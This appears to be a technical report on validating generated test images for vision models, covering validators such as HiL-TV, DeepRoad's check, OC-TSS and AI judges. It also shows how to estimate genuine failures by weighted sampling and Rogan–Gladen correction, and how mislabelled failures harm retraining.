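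The images in this test came from ordinary text-to-image models, without any search for ones that a classifier gets wrong. The results make it likely that a recent model would do better than GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 on generated photographs. They are weak evidence about noisy 28-by-28-pixel digits, where GPT-5.1 (0.263 on DLFuzz) did worse than the older GPT-4o (0.465). The human labels for the digits already exist, so rerunning that part of the comparison with a current model would take little work.

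### Comparing an image with its original

A tester who alters real photographs has the originals, which DeepNaqqal and a prompted model, in the form Maryam and colleagues tested, don't use. Delaram Ghobari and colleagues built HiL-TV to use them, and presented it at the ICSE conference in May 2025 in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. The tool judges pairs of images, and a pair is valid if the altered image is an acceptable version of the original.

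HiL-TV computes 13 numbers that compare the two images and gives its classifier those numbers instead of the pixels. Some, such as structural similarity and VIF (the score Hu and colleagues based their limits on), compare pixels directly. Others compare what a pretrained network extracts from each image. The classifier is simple, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), because it has to retrain within moments while a person waits.

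The labelling then proceeds in a loop:

1. People label a first batch of pairs, and the classifier trains on them.
2. The classifier predicts a label for every remaining pair and keeps the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold.
3. People label a random selection of the pairs that are left.
4. The classifier retrains on all the labels so far, and the loop returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.

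This is a form of active learning, in which people label the pairs the classifier is unsure about. Step 4 has a weakness, because "all the labels" includes labels the classifier itself assigned. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a pair, nobody looks at that pair again, and the wrong label becomes training data.

### Two very different datasets

The industrial dataset came from SmartInside AI, a company that looks for defects in photographs of power equipment. The company wanted to know whether a system developed on South Korean images would work in Canadian weather. A diffusion model added light, moderate or heavy rain, fog or snow to 847 photographs, producing 7,623 altered images. Two trained labellers removed those with lost structure, severe distortion or invented objects. Their agreement was good (kappa 0.69), and the team dropped the images they disagreed about. Experts at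 the company then checked the images that had passed, because a valid image here must also keep its label. For example, added snow must not hide a crack in an insulator or make a sound one look cracked. The final dataset had 6,493 pairs, of which 54.2% were valid.

The public dataset contains 1,574 pairs from Hu and colleagues' experiment, each made up of a small CIFAR-10 photograph and a copy altered with frost, JPEG compression, or a change in brightness or contrast. A pair counts as valid if people gave the same answer for both images when asked whether they showed a car. This condition is easy to meet, and 80.7% of the pairs met it. For example, a pair is still valid if the alteration makes a dog look like a frog, because neither is a car.

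Ghobari and colleagues ran HiL-TV with 720 combinations of settings on each dataset. The table shows the least human labelling it needed to reach 96% and 99% accuracy. Accuracy covers the whole dataset, and the pairs that people labelled count as correct. The last two columns are this report's own calculations. One gives the accuracy on the pairs that HiL-TV decided by itself. The other gives the overall accuracy if people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs and the tester accepted the rest.

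| Dataset | Labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on HiL-TV's own decisions | Random labelling, accept the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 19.5% | 96% | 95% | 63% |
| Industrial | 43.0% | 99% | 98% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 94% | 97% |

On the power equipment, HiL-TV saves a lot of work, since people label about 1,270 pairs and it handles the other 5,200 or so with few errors. It saves little work on CIFAR-10, where reaching 99% accuracy means labelling four fifths of the images by hand. After seeing the results, the company decided that it would label at most 40% of the images for 96% accuracy and 60% for 99%. CIFAR-10 exceeds both limits. Real results would probably be a little worse than those in the table, which come from the best of 720 settings, because a tester would have to choose the settings in advance.

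The difference probably comes from the images. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves the comparison scores little detail to measure. On the industrial dataset, validity had a correlation of 0.78 with the similarity of features extracted by a pretrained network and 0.70 with VIF. On CIFAR-10, no score had a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction. A VAE's reconstruction error was nearly useless on both datasets, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.09. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that their VAE was poorly suited to the industrial images.

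### Where the 12.9% comes from

The study reports that HiL-TV improves average accuracy by at least 12.9% over two validators that each rely on a single score, one on VIF and the other on a VAE's reconstruction error. This figure is the sum of 5.4 for using several scores and 7.5 for active learning. But in the detailed results, 5.4 is the gain in precision over the VIF validator, and the gain in accuracy is 4.6. Adding the accuracy gains gives 12.1 (own calculation). This correction doesn't change the study's conclusion, but 12.1 is the better figure to quote.

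All the methods received the same number of human labels, between 25% and 75% of each dataset, and HiL-TV averaged 97.0% accuracy over 20 repetitions at each level. Part of the gain from active learning may come from how the study scored the methods. It tested each one on the pairs outside its training data. In active learning, people label the pairs that the classifier finds hard, which probably leaves easier pairs for the test. This helps someone who wants a clean set of images, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become much better at hard cases.

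### Choosing between them

A tester should first have people label a random sample of the generator's reported failures. If they reject only 4%, as on MNIST, a validator has almost nothing to remove and can easily discard more valid images than invalid ones. The sample also shows whether a validator works, provided it contains enough invalid images. Estimating the validator's detection rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 invalid images. To find that many, people would have to judge about 520 images at SVHN's share of invalid images and about 2,500 at MNIST's (own calculations).

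With a hundred or more labelled images from the same generator, including a few dozen invalid ones, training a network like DeepNaqqal is a sensible choice. Once trained, it takes little compute to check more images, and on the house-number images generated by DeepJanus and DeepXplore, DeepNaqqal did clearly better than accepting every image. With fewer labelled images, it is better to prompt a recent vision-language model and use the labels to check its answers.

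If the generator adds weather, noise or blur to real photographs, the originals are worth using in validation. HiL-TV suits large images and testers who can label at least a fifth of them. It works much less well for generators that change an object's shape, because its scores mostly measure how much an image has changed, and a digit can change a lot and remain the same digit. For those generators, a vision-language model that is given the seed image and its label, as in Duan and colleagues' method, is more promising.

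A trained validator takes a lot of work to maintain if a team switches generators every few months, because labels from old generators are of limited use for new ones. A prompted model needs no retraining, but the team still has to check it against human judgments for each new generator. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on more than nine in ten of Sinvad's digits, but a tester who relied on that result to filter DLFuzz's digits would have lost most of them.

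## Checking labels in edited driving scenes

An image of a digit has one label, so a validator can accept or reject the whole image. A street scene may have dozens of labels, and an edit can make one of them wrong while the others stay correct. Testers of driving systems often edit a labelled picture, changing sunshine to fog or countryside to desert, and keep the old labels. The edited picture can look convincing even if a labelled pedestrian is no longer in it.

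For an object detector, the label is a set of boxes, each with a class such as car or pedestrian. An edited scene keeps its label only if every box still fits its object and no new object lacks a box. This is less likely in scenes with more objects. If each of ten objects independently has a 98% chance of still having a correct box after the edit, about 18% of scenes will have at least one wrong box (own calculation).

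A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so its label is a map of the whole image. A distant pedestrian measuring 20 by 60 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 1,280 by 800 image. If an edit erases the pedestrian, the original map is still about 99.9% correct, but the most important part is wrong.

A steering model returns an angle, and testers allow it some error. Suppose the correct angle is 0° and the tolerance is 10°. If an edit bends the road so that a driver should now steer 12° to the left, a model that does so is correct, but a tester still using the 0° label records a failure. The correct angle can also change even if the road's shape stays the same, because a driver may take the same bend differently on snow.

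### One lost pedestrian and one new car

Suppose a street photograph has ten labelled objects. An edit erases one labelled pedestrian and adds an unlabelled parked car. The detector finds eight of the nine remaining labelled objects, the new car, and nothing else. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that match a labelled object.

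| | Old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled objects | 10 | 10 |
| Found | 8 | 9 |
| Missed | 2 | 1 |
| False detections | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| Precision | 89% | 100% |

Scoring with the old labels counts two errors against the detector, one for missing a pedestrian who isn't in the image and one for detecting the new car. If the detector had missed the new car, both sets of labels would give a recall of 80% and a precision of 100%. The old labels would then give the right scores by accident, because they would count the absent pedestrian as the missed object instead of the car.

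An edit can also make a label's box partly wrong. Testers usually match a detection to a label by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require a score of at least 0.5. If an edit shortens a van so that it fills 45% of its old box, a detector that draws a perfect box around the new van scores 0.45. The tester then counts a missed van and a false detection.

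### DeepRoad's distance from the training images

DeepRoad, a tool from 2018, used a GAN to redraw sunny road footage as snow or heavy rain. It reported a failure if a model's steering angle changed by more than a set limit. For one model in snow, raising the limit from 10° to 40° cut the number of reported failures from 4,839 to 653. DeepRoad's developers warned that the GAN could drop trees or cars from a scene, which would undermine the comparison.

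They also built an input check, which works as follows:

1. Pass the image through VGG, a network pretrained on photographs, and record its features at one layer and the correlations between features at another. The correlations describe texture.
2. Do the same for a sample of training images, then use principal component analysis to compress all the results to three numbers per image.
3. Average the distances from the new image to its N nearest training images, and reject it if the average exceeds a threshold θ.

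If d₍ₖ₎(x) is the distance from image x to its k-th nearest training image, the check accepts x when

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_{(k)}(x) < \theta$$

The experiment used 600 training images, 600 images to check and N = 100. With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. All the images were frames from real videos, so people could presumably have recognised the road in nearly all of them. The check detects unfamiliar weather, which is useful in a car whose network was trained only on sunny images. But a tester who used it to validate weather edits would discard most of them.

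The developers deliberately chose real frames and reported no run on the GAN's own images, so the experiment gives no error rate for edited scenes. The compression step uses the new images together with the training images, so the same image can pass in one batch and fail in another.

The SelfOracle paper later reimplemented DeepRoad's check and tested whether it could warn of crashes in a simulator. The check raised an alarm in 33% of the stretches before a crash, compared with 77% for SelfOracle's VAE, with similar false-alarm rates (10% and 12%). This test doesn't measure validity either, but it suggests that the check's features work poorly even for the purpose DeepRoad designed them for.

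### Scores for whole images and whole datasets

Some researchers use image-quality scores as a stand-in for validity. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests models on images with up to four alterations at once, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each at one of six levels. It separates plausible combinations from absurd ones using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares features of a set of altered images with those of the originals. A low KID means the two sets are alike.

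In one example, a picture looked valid when altered with settings that scored 0.043 but not with settings that scored 0.088. After looking at examples, Arif and colleagues set the limit for that dataset at roughly 0.06. But in other examples, some images were identifiable while others with the same score were not, and some images with worse scores were easier to identify than images with better ones.

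This is unsurprising because TestifAI computes one KID for all the images altered with the same settings, so an image that the alteration ruins gets the same score as the others. TestifAI can also predict the KID of combinations it hasn't run, but the average error was about 0.1 on two of its five benchmarks, which is larger than the 0.06 limit, although a sensible limit differs between datasets.

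KID doesn't use the labels, so it can't show whether they still fit. One of Arif and colleagues' alterations to road scenes shifts the image by up to 100 pixels. Every car remains clear, but a tester has to move all the bounding boxes by the same amount.

A comparison of class totals has a similar weakness. *SceneCrafter* (2025), which presents a tool for editing driving scenes, compares real and generated images by running a segmentation model on both. Across 8,000 images, the shares of pixels in 26 classes were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01133, where 0 means identical shares. This shows only that the generated scenes contain about the right amount of road and sky.

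Pedestrians hardly affect such a total. If they make up 0.3% of all pixels and the edits erase half of them, with the other classes filling the gaps in proportion to their share of the pixels, the divergence would be about 0.0006, a twentieth of the reported value (own calculation). If one scene loses a pedestrian and another gains one of the same size, the total doesn't change.

### Comparing road maps before and after the edit

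A closer check compares each edited image with its own original. Baresi, Hu and colleagues used this kind of check while testing lane-keeping systems in a simulator, in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024, presented at ICSE 2025). They edited the camera images in three ways. Instruction-editing gives a diffusion model the image and a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a step that reworks the whole image so that its parts fit together, using the original's edges as a guide.

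The check runs a segmentation network on the original and the edited image to find the road in each. It then computes OC-TSS, a similarity score that is 1 if the two road regions match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common. It rejects any edited image that scores below 0.9.

To choose this threshold, Baresi and colleagues sorted 150 simulator images into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared scores within and between the groups. They wanted a strict limit and chose 0.9 after looking at what it accepted. This calibration is better suited to gross errors, such as a straight road that becomes a bend, than to a lane edge that moves half a metre on a road that stays straight.

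They then showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. The check had accepted half of these pairs and rejected the other half. A verdict needed the agreement of at least two thirds of the participants, which left 21 pairs in dispute. (The split of the disputed pairs is an own calculation.)

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road | Disputed |
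|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepted | 48 | 3 | 3 |
| Check rejected | 16 | 20 | 18 |

The study reports that the check wrongly accepted 3% of the 87 undisputed pairs and wrongly rejected 18%. These figures make the errors look smaller than they are because both are shares of all pairs, valid and invalid. The check accepted 3 of the 23 invalid images, so it detected 87% of them. It rejected 16 of the 64 valid images, or 25%. Its accuracy is 78%, compared with 74% for accepting every image (own calculations).

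Of the 51 accepted images, 3 (about 6%) are invalid, which is the most useful figure for a tester. With so few images, the true share could be from about 1% to 16% (own calculations). If people had also rejected the three disputed pairs, the observed share would be 6 of 54, or 11%.

The detection rate of 87% is probably higher than the check would achieve in ordinary use. The researchers picked equal numbers of accepted and rejected images, but the check rejects only about 48% of images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from plain inpainting. With equal numbers of images from each method, it would reject about 20% overall. If the survey's results for accepted and rejected images still hold in that mix, the detection rate falls to about 70%, and the share of valid images rejected falls to about 11% (own calculations). The validity rates of 52% to 99%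 in the study's introduction match the check's own acceptance rates, so they aren't human judgements.

The check rejected some inpainted images even though inpainting leaves the road unchanged. Either the segmentation network misread the unchanged road, or the new background contained something that looked like more road. These rejections were rare but made up one sixth of the surveyed pairs, which may have inflated the number of valid images that the check rejected.

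The edited scenes led to 600 failures across four driving systems, 411 of them from instruction-editing (own calculation). The check also rejected this method's images most often, so any invalid images it missed most likely came from instruction-editing too. The survey doesn't show how many it missed, because the researchers didn't choose the survey images for having caused failures, and searching for failures tends to collect images with wrong labels. Most of the survey images also came from the diffusion models, whereas a faster network trained to imitate those models generated the scenes during the simulated drives.

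Even a perfect road map doesn't show how weather affects steering. Baresi and colleagues excluded edits such as snow and rain because they change the car's grip. But they kept "winter", which an image model may well depict with snow on the road.

In a further experiment with city streets, they applied the check to roads, pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, and required at least 0.9 for each. The edited scenes caused 25 red-light violations and three collisions. The study reports no human check of these images. A segmentation map records where a traffic light is but not its colour, so if the edit turned a red light green, the check would accept the image and the tester would record a violation.

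A score for a whole class can also miss the disappearance of one person. Suppose an image shows a nearby pedestrian of 5,000 pixels and a distant one of 300. If OC-TSS behaves like ordinary overlap, the score would stay high even if the distant pedestrian disappeared, because 94% of the pedestrian area would remain (own calculation).

### When the judge misses the same pedestrian

A segmentation network used to check edited scenes may have trouble with the same objects as the model under test, because both are vision models. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) looks for errors that segmentation networks make repeatedly, such as labelling a person as a fire hydrant. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) reviews ways to find objects that these networks overlook in street scenes.

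If the model under test and the judge make the same errors, the model can look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 edited scenes each contain one pedestrian whom people can still see. The model misses 100 of them, and the judge also misses 100. Because the judge detected all 1,000 in the original scenes, it marks the 100 it missed as removed by the edit, and the tester discards those scenes. If the two networks err independently, they miss about ten of the same pedestrians, so the model fails on about 90 of the remaining 900 scenes, which is still 10%. But if they miss 60 of the same pedestrians, the tester discards 60 of the model's real failures. The model then fails on only 40 of the remaining 900 scenes, or 4.4%, which is less than half its true failure rate.

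The judge can also wrongly accept a scene. If it missed a small pedestrian in the original and the edit then erases that person, its maps of the two images agree and the scene passes. The model under test correctly detects nobody, but this counts as a failure because the old label still includes the pedestrian. Comparing the judge's map of the edited scene with the known labels, instead of with its map of the original, would prevent this mistake. Baresi and colleagues had an exact road map from the simulator and used it for inpainting, but their check ran the segmentation network on both images.

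Neither this study nor DILLEMA measures how often the judge and the model under test miss the same object. There is some evidence that judges get worse on altered images. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a segmentation model's overlap score was 0.66 on clean road images. With Gaussian noise, it averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. Noise doesn't move objects, so a check based on this model would report changes that never happened. With another kind of noise, the score fell to 0.50, but a driving system still completed all its runs in one simulator. The judge can evidently fail on images that a driving system handles well, although the two results come from different road scenes.

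A judge with a different design and different training data should share fewer errors with the model under test. The tester can measure this by counting the visible objects that both networks miss in a few hundred hand-labelled edited scenes.

### Checking each object

People can check objects one at a time, but few studies ask them to. The DILLEMA study, by Baresi and colleagues, comes closest. The researchers took 100 random edited images from SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset, and asked workers whether the roads, vehicles and pedestrians were still there. They also checked 300 random ImageNet photographs, of which one lost its label. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers dropped the question if fewer than four agreed. The counts in the last column are this report's own calculations from the published percentages.

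| | Questions | Dropped | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 100 | 7 | 98.9% (92 of 93) |
| Vehicles | 25 | 1 | 100% (24 of 24) |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 2 | 84.6% (11 of 13) |

Image generators probably find small figures like pedestrians harder to preserve, but the evidence here is two bad answers out of 13. The difference from vehicles could be chance (p = 0.12 by Fisher's exact test, own calculation). Between 73% and 87% of the 15 images kept their pedestrians, depending on how the two dropped questions would have been answered.

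These images were a random sample of all the driving scenes DILLEMA generated. The study reports a separate check of failing images for ImageNet but not for driving, so we don't know how many of the segmentation model's apparent errors came from wrong labels.

The missing pedestrians probably don't explain most of the errors. On edited scenes, the model recognised 38% of the pedestrian pixels, and its error rate was 34 percentage points higher than on the originals. If the edits had erased 15% of those pixels, the model would have recognised about 45% of the rest, so the missing pixels would account for seven of the 34 points (own calculation).

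Sidewalks are a bigger concern because the survey included no question about them, even though the model's accuracy on them fell from 97% to 38%, the largest drop the study describes. Snow or a redrawn verge could easily have covered them. The survey also checked only whether things were still present, so it wouldn't detect a pedestrian who had moved half a step to the left and no longer matched the pixel map.

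Other projects automate parts of an object-by-object check. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) describes a tool that crops the area around each removed object and uses a vision-language model to check whether the object is still visible. If the model finds that the object is gone, the tool also compares the edges in the old and new crops, and keeps the edit only if it passes both tests. A similar query to the model could reveal objects that an edit removed by accident.

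*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) replaces the original boxes. A general-purpose detector, GroundingDINO, draws new ones on the edited image, and the pipeline keeps those with a confidence above 0.35 that cover at least 5% of the picture. The vehicle's class still comes from the original image, and the team removes images with extra vehicles or distorted shapes. This may be good enough for the training data the team needed. A test set labelled this way would measure how well one detector agrees with another, and distant cars would have no box because they cover too little of the picture.

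If a simulator draws the scene, its records can supply the correct answer. *FogDrive* (2026) audits the boxes in a synthetic dataset of foggy roads by comparing them with a map that the simulator produces from its list of objects. The audit covers 8,096 images and has two rules, both fixed before anyone saw the results. Every visible patch of vehicle of at least 100 pixels must have a box covering half of it, and at least 10% of the pixels in every box must belong to a vehicle. Of the 13,319 boxes, 765 (5.7%, own calculation) broke the second rule. The audit uses no neural network, so it avoids the circularity. It stops working once an image model repaints the scene, because the simulator has no record of what the model has drawn.

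People therefore need to check the labels in repainted scenes. A tester can show them a cut-out of each labelled object with some of its surroundings, and ask what the object is and whether the box still fits. Cut-outs can't reveal a car that has no box, so people also need to see each whole scene once and mark anything unlabelled. For 100 scenes with ten objects each, two people would give 2,000 answers about objects and 200 about whole scenes (own calculation), whereas 100 digit images would take only 200 answers. This check would also be worth doing for the images that Weissl and colleagues generated with HyNeA to test an object detector.

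A tester can still use a scene with one bad label by correcting the boxes or excluding the affected areas from the score. In the example with the lost pedestrian and the new car, excluding both leaves nine labelled objects, of which the detector found eight. Its recall is then 89% and its precision 100%, close to the result with fully corrected labels.

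## Counting and reporting the failures that remain

Developers have to look into every failure a tester passes on, and Dola and colleagues warn that developers may abandon a generator that wastes too much of their time. The tester therefore needs to estimate how many of the reported failures are genuine. In an invented example, a generator reports 1,000 failures of a digit classifier, and a validator accepts 900 and rejects 100. The tester draws 180 of the accepted images and 50 of the rejected ones at random. Two people who can't see the seed label name the digit in each image or say there is none, and a third person settles any disagreement.

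### Estimating the total from a sample

| What people saw | Accepted (180 of 900) | Rejected (50 of 100) | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed digit | 99 | 12 | 519 |
| Another digit, and the model was wrong | 18 | 3 | 96 |
| Another digit, and the model was right | 35 | 5 | 185 |
| No digit | 28 | 30 | 200 |

Each accepted image in the sample represents five images and each rejected one represents two, so the first estimate is 5 × 99 + 2 × 12 = 519. The first two rows are the genuine failures, and their estimates add up to 615. Without the weights, the tester would estimate 574 from the 132 genuine failures among the 230 sampled images. That is too low because rejected images make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

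To get a confidence interval, let N be the number of images in a group, n the number sampled from it, and p the share of the sample that are genuine failures (0.65 for accepted images and 0.30 for rejected ones). The standard error of the total is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}} N^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}$$

This gives 29, so the 95% interval runs from about 558 to 672. Halving its width would take about 470 accepted images instead of 180. The interval covers only random sampling error, not people's mistakes. If disputed images remain, the tester also has to give the bounds described earlier.

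The validator hardly helps with this count. If the tester had ignored it and drawn 230 images from all 1,000, the margin would have been 55 instead of 57. Filtering doesn't help much either, because it throws away about 30 genuine failures and raises their share only from 61.5% to 65%.

Sampling both accepted and rejected images shows how well the validator works. By the weighted counts, it accepted 760 of 800 valid images (95%) and rejected 60 of 200 invalid ones (30%). The unweighted sample would give 88% and 52%, making the validator look much better at catching invalid images than it is. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a classifier to search police crash reports, also estimated the classifier's error rates from weighted counts.

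### Correcting the validator's acceptance rate

Suppose the team runs the generator again, has no money for a survey, and knows only that the validator accepted 90% of the new images. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in a few lines. Let q be the acceptance rate and v the share of images that are valid. As before, t is the share of valid images that the validator accepts and d its detection rate for invalid ones. The accepted images are the valid ones it accepts plus the invalid ones it misses:

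$$q = v\,t + (1-v)(1-d)$$

Solving for v gives the estimator:

$$\hat v=\frac{q+d-1}{t+d-1}=\frac{0.90+0.30-1}{0.95+0.30-1}=\frac{0.20}{0.25}=0.80$$

So about 80% of the new images are valid, although the validator accepted 90%. The formula ignores labels, so it doesn't give the number of genuine failures. In the first campaign, 615 of the 800 valid images were genuine failures. To estimate the number among the new images, the tester would have to assume that this share stayed the same.

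The formula is useful only for applying existing error rates to images that nobody has looked at. It adds nothing to the first campaign, where people's answers already give 80%. Small mistakes in the error rates greatly affect the result. In the table, the acceptance rate stays at 90% and one error rate changes at a time.

| Valid images accepted | Invalid images rejected | Estimated valid share |
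|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 86% |
| 95% | 30% | 80% |
| 95% | 20% | 67% |
| 95% | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 30% | 100% |
| 88% | 30% | 111% |

Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like the last one can arise when the error rates come from data that don't match the new sample. The tester can at least see that such a result is wrong, but the 67% in the third row could be just as wrong and still look reasonable.

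The trouble is the denominator, t + d − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for one that accepts valid and invalid images equally often. Here it is 0.25, so an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by four. SelfOracle's J on the house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's survey was about the same, 0.26 (own calculation). If the new campaign has n images, and the error rates come from m valid and r invalid images, the variance is

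$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v)=\frac{1}{(t+d-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{t(1-t)\,\hat v^2}{m}+\frac{d(1-d)(1-\hat v)^2}{r}\right]$$

If the rates come from a random sample of 400 valid and 100 invalid images, which is more than most studies have, the 95% interval for the valid share runs from 68% to 92%. Having people judge 40 random images from the new campaign would be about as precise.

With a detection rate of 10% instead of 30%, J falls to 0.05. The expected acceptance rate then lies between 90% and 95% whatever the generator produces, so it provides almost no information about validity. If the true valid share were 80%, the interval would run from 29% to 131%.

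Even with a high J, the corrected estimate can be imprecise if one of the two groups used to measure the error rates is small. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive. The test's J was 0.91, but the study behind its error rates included only 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. A tester who used the 19 invalid digits in Riccio and Tonella's survey to estimate an error rate would have a similar problem.

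The simple interval based on this variance also performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. A common alternative is a bootstrap, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses to correct an AI judge's verdicts. It redraws both the data and the judge's error rates 10,000 times and applies the formula each time. It redraws whole papers because verdicts about the same paper are related. A tester could likewise redraw whole groups of images that share a seed.

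### Error rates measured on other images

An interval is useful only if the error rates behind it were measured on the same kind of image. DAIV rejected all of DeepJanus's house-number images and none of Sinvad's, so rates measured on one generator's images would be useless for the other's.

Comparisons are especially risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied AI judges that mark other models' answers. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one of the two subjects tested, correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A team that compares two generators, or two versions of its classifier, could make the same mistake. Fiedler recommends first measuring J separately for each side, but this requires much of the labelling that shared error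 rates were meant to avoid.

Once people have labelled some of the new images, PPI++ is a safer method, and it performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from people's answers on this sample and adjusts them by the difference between the judge's average verdict on the sample and on the remaining data. It scales this adjustment to reduce the variance, so a poor judge affects the estimate less.

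### A changed label can still be a failure

If people see a 1 in an image and the model classifies it as a 7, the model is wrong, whether the seed was a 4 or a 9. Many testers would discard this image because its label changed. In the invented campaign, about 281 valid images have a new label, and the model is wrong on 96 of them. A tester who counts only label-preserving images reports 519 of the 615 failures, missing about one in six.

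Relabelling recovers these failures without extra work if people have named the class they see, rather than only saying whether the original label still fits. Maryam and colleagues asked for the class, but their results table reports only whether valid images kept their label, not which other classes people named. With the larger step, 363 images kept their label and another 324 were valid with a different one (own calculation), so between 363 and 687 of these images are genuine failures. Most of the 324 are probably false alarms, because a search often pushes an image towards the class that the model then returns, but the published counts aren't enough to check this.

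Ordinary photographs need relabelling too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) took the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all get wrong and checked them against newer labels by Volkov and colleagues. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. For 71%, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. Keeping only the failures that several models share, in order to find the hardest images, can also raise the share of wrong labels. In Guo's data, that share rose by a factor of 1.34 each time extra models halved the number of remaining images.

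Correcting labels doesn't necessarily change which model looks best. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model misclassified. In its ImageNet part, 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring with corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved each of the top ten models by at most two places. Guo recommends publishing the accuracy on corrected labels alongside the original accuracy.

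### Retraining on failures with wrong labels

Teams often add the failures they find to the training data, with the seed label as the correct answer. In the invented campaign, that label is wrong for 45% of the 900 accepted images. For 175 of them, the model had answered correctly, and retraining would teach it the wrong answer. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues more generally that keeping an image's old label creates errors whenever the alteration has changed what the image most likely shows.

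*Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) reports retraining an ImageNet classifier on the failures from each of five generators. Accuracy rose from 76.15% to between 78% and 83% with three of them, but fell to 72.90% with DeepSmartFuzzer and 72.16% with DeepTest. The paper attributes the drops to lost labels, but no human checked the images. The explanation is also hard to accept for DeepTest, which apparently contributed only 614 images to a training set of 100,000.

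Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, measured the effect properly, though with real photographs instead of generated ones. They used existing annotations to write millions of yes/no questions, in pairs with opposite answers, and collected the pairs that a vision-language model got wrong. One of them examined 100 of these failures and found 45 clear model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. Among pairs chosen whether or not the model had failed on them, about 17% of the labels differed from a person's, so here too the search for failures had turned up a higher share of wrong labels.

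They retrained the model on 12,000 unfiltered failures and, separately, on 12,000 failures that had passed a check. Three AI judges answered each question without seeing its label, and a pair of questions passed only if the majority answer matched the label for both. The table gives the share of pairs the model got right in a separate set that a person had labelled and that was not selected for failures.

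| Training data | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 87.4% |
| Unchecked failures | 80.8% |
| Checked failures | 92.4% |
| Checked pairs, chosen regardless of failure | 92.0% |

Both sets of failures were the same size, so the 11.6-point gap comes from which failures the model was trained on. Most of the loss in accuracy was on questions such as whether there is *no* toaster in a picture. When the object was absent, the model's accuracy fell from 88% of pairs to 4% after training on unchecked failures. That weakness is specific to this kind of question, so a digit classifier wouldn't necessarily lose as much. The last row surprisingly suggests that correct labels mattered far more than choosing failures.

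The usual checks on a retrained model didn't reveal the problem. The model trained on unchecked data went from 10% to 76% correct on failures held back from training, and on four standard benchmarks it stayed within 0.7 points of the model trained on checked data. A team therefore needs a test set that has independent labels and isn't made up of failures.

A filter that is good enough for retraining can still be bad for counting failures. On the 100 examined failures, the judges let through only one of the 37 wrong labels, but also only 30 of the 45 clear errors (own calculation). Losing a third of the clear errors matters little for retraining if plenty remain, but it would make a count badly wrong. In the invented campaign, the safest training images are the 172 valid ones in the sample, with the labels people gave them.

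### What a report has to state

For the invented campaign, the result fits in a few lines: the generator reported 1,000 failures, of which an estimated 615 (95% interval 558 to 672) were genuine, including 519 that kept the seed label. For readers to check such a figure, the report also has to state:

- The denominator of every percentage. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded disputed images, and only the counts in their table reveal that the totals still include them.
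- How the tester drew the sample, including how many images came from the accepted and the rejected group and which weights the estimate uses. If nobody looked at the rejected images, the count covers only the accepted ones.
- The exact question and the answers on offer, and whether people saw the seed label. Without this, readers can't tell whether the question was leading or whether relabelling was possible.
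- How many images the assessors disagreed on and what happened to them. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* gives the share that it dropped from its power-equipment dataset, about 13%.
- Both of the validator's error rates, with the number of valid and invalid images behind each and the generator they came from. The two errors have different costs. Accepting an invalid image can send a developer after a failure that doesn't exist, while rejecting a valid one loses a good test.
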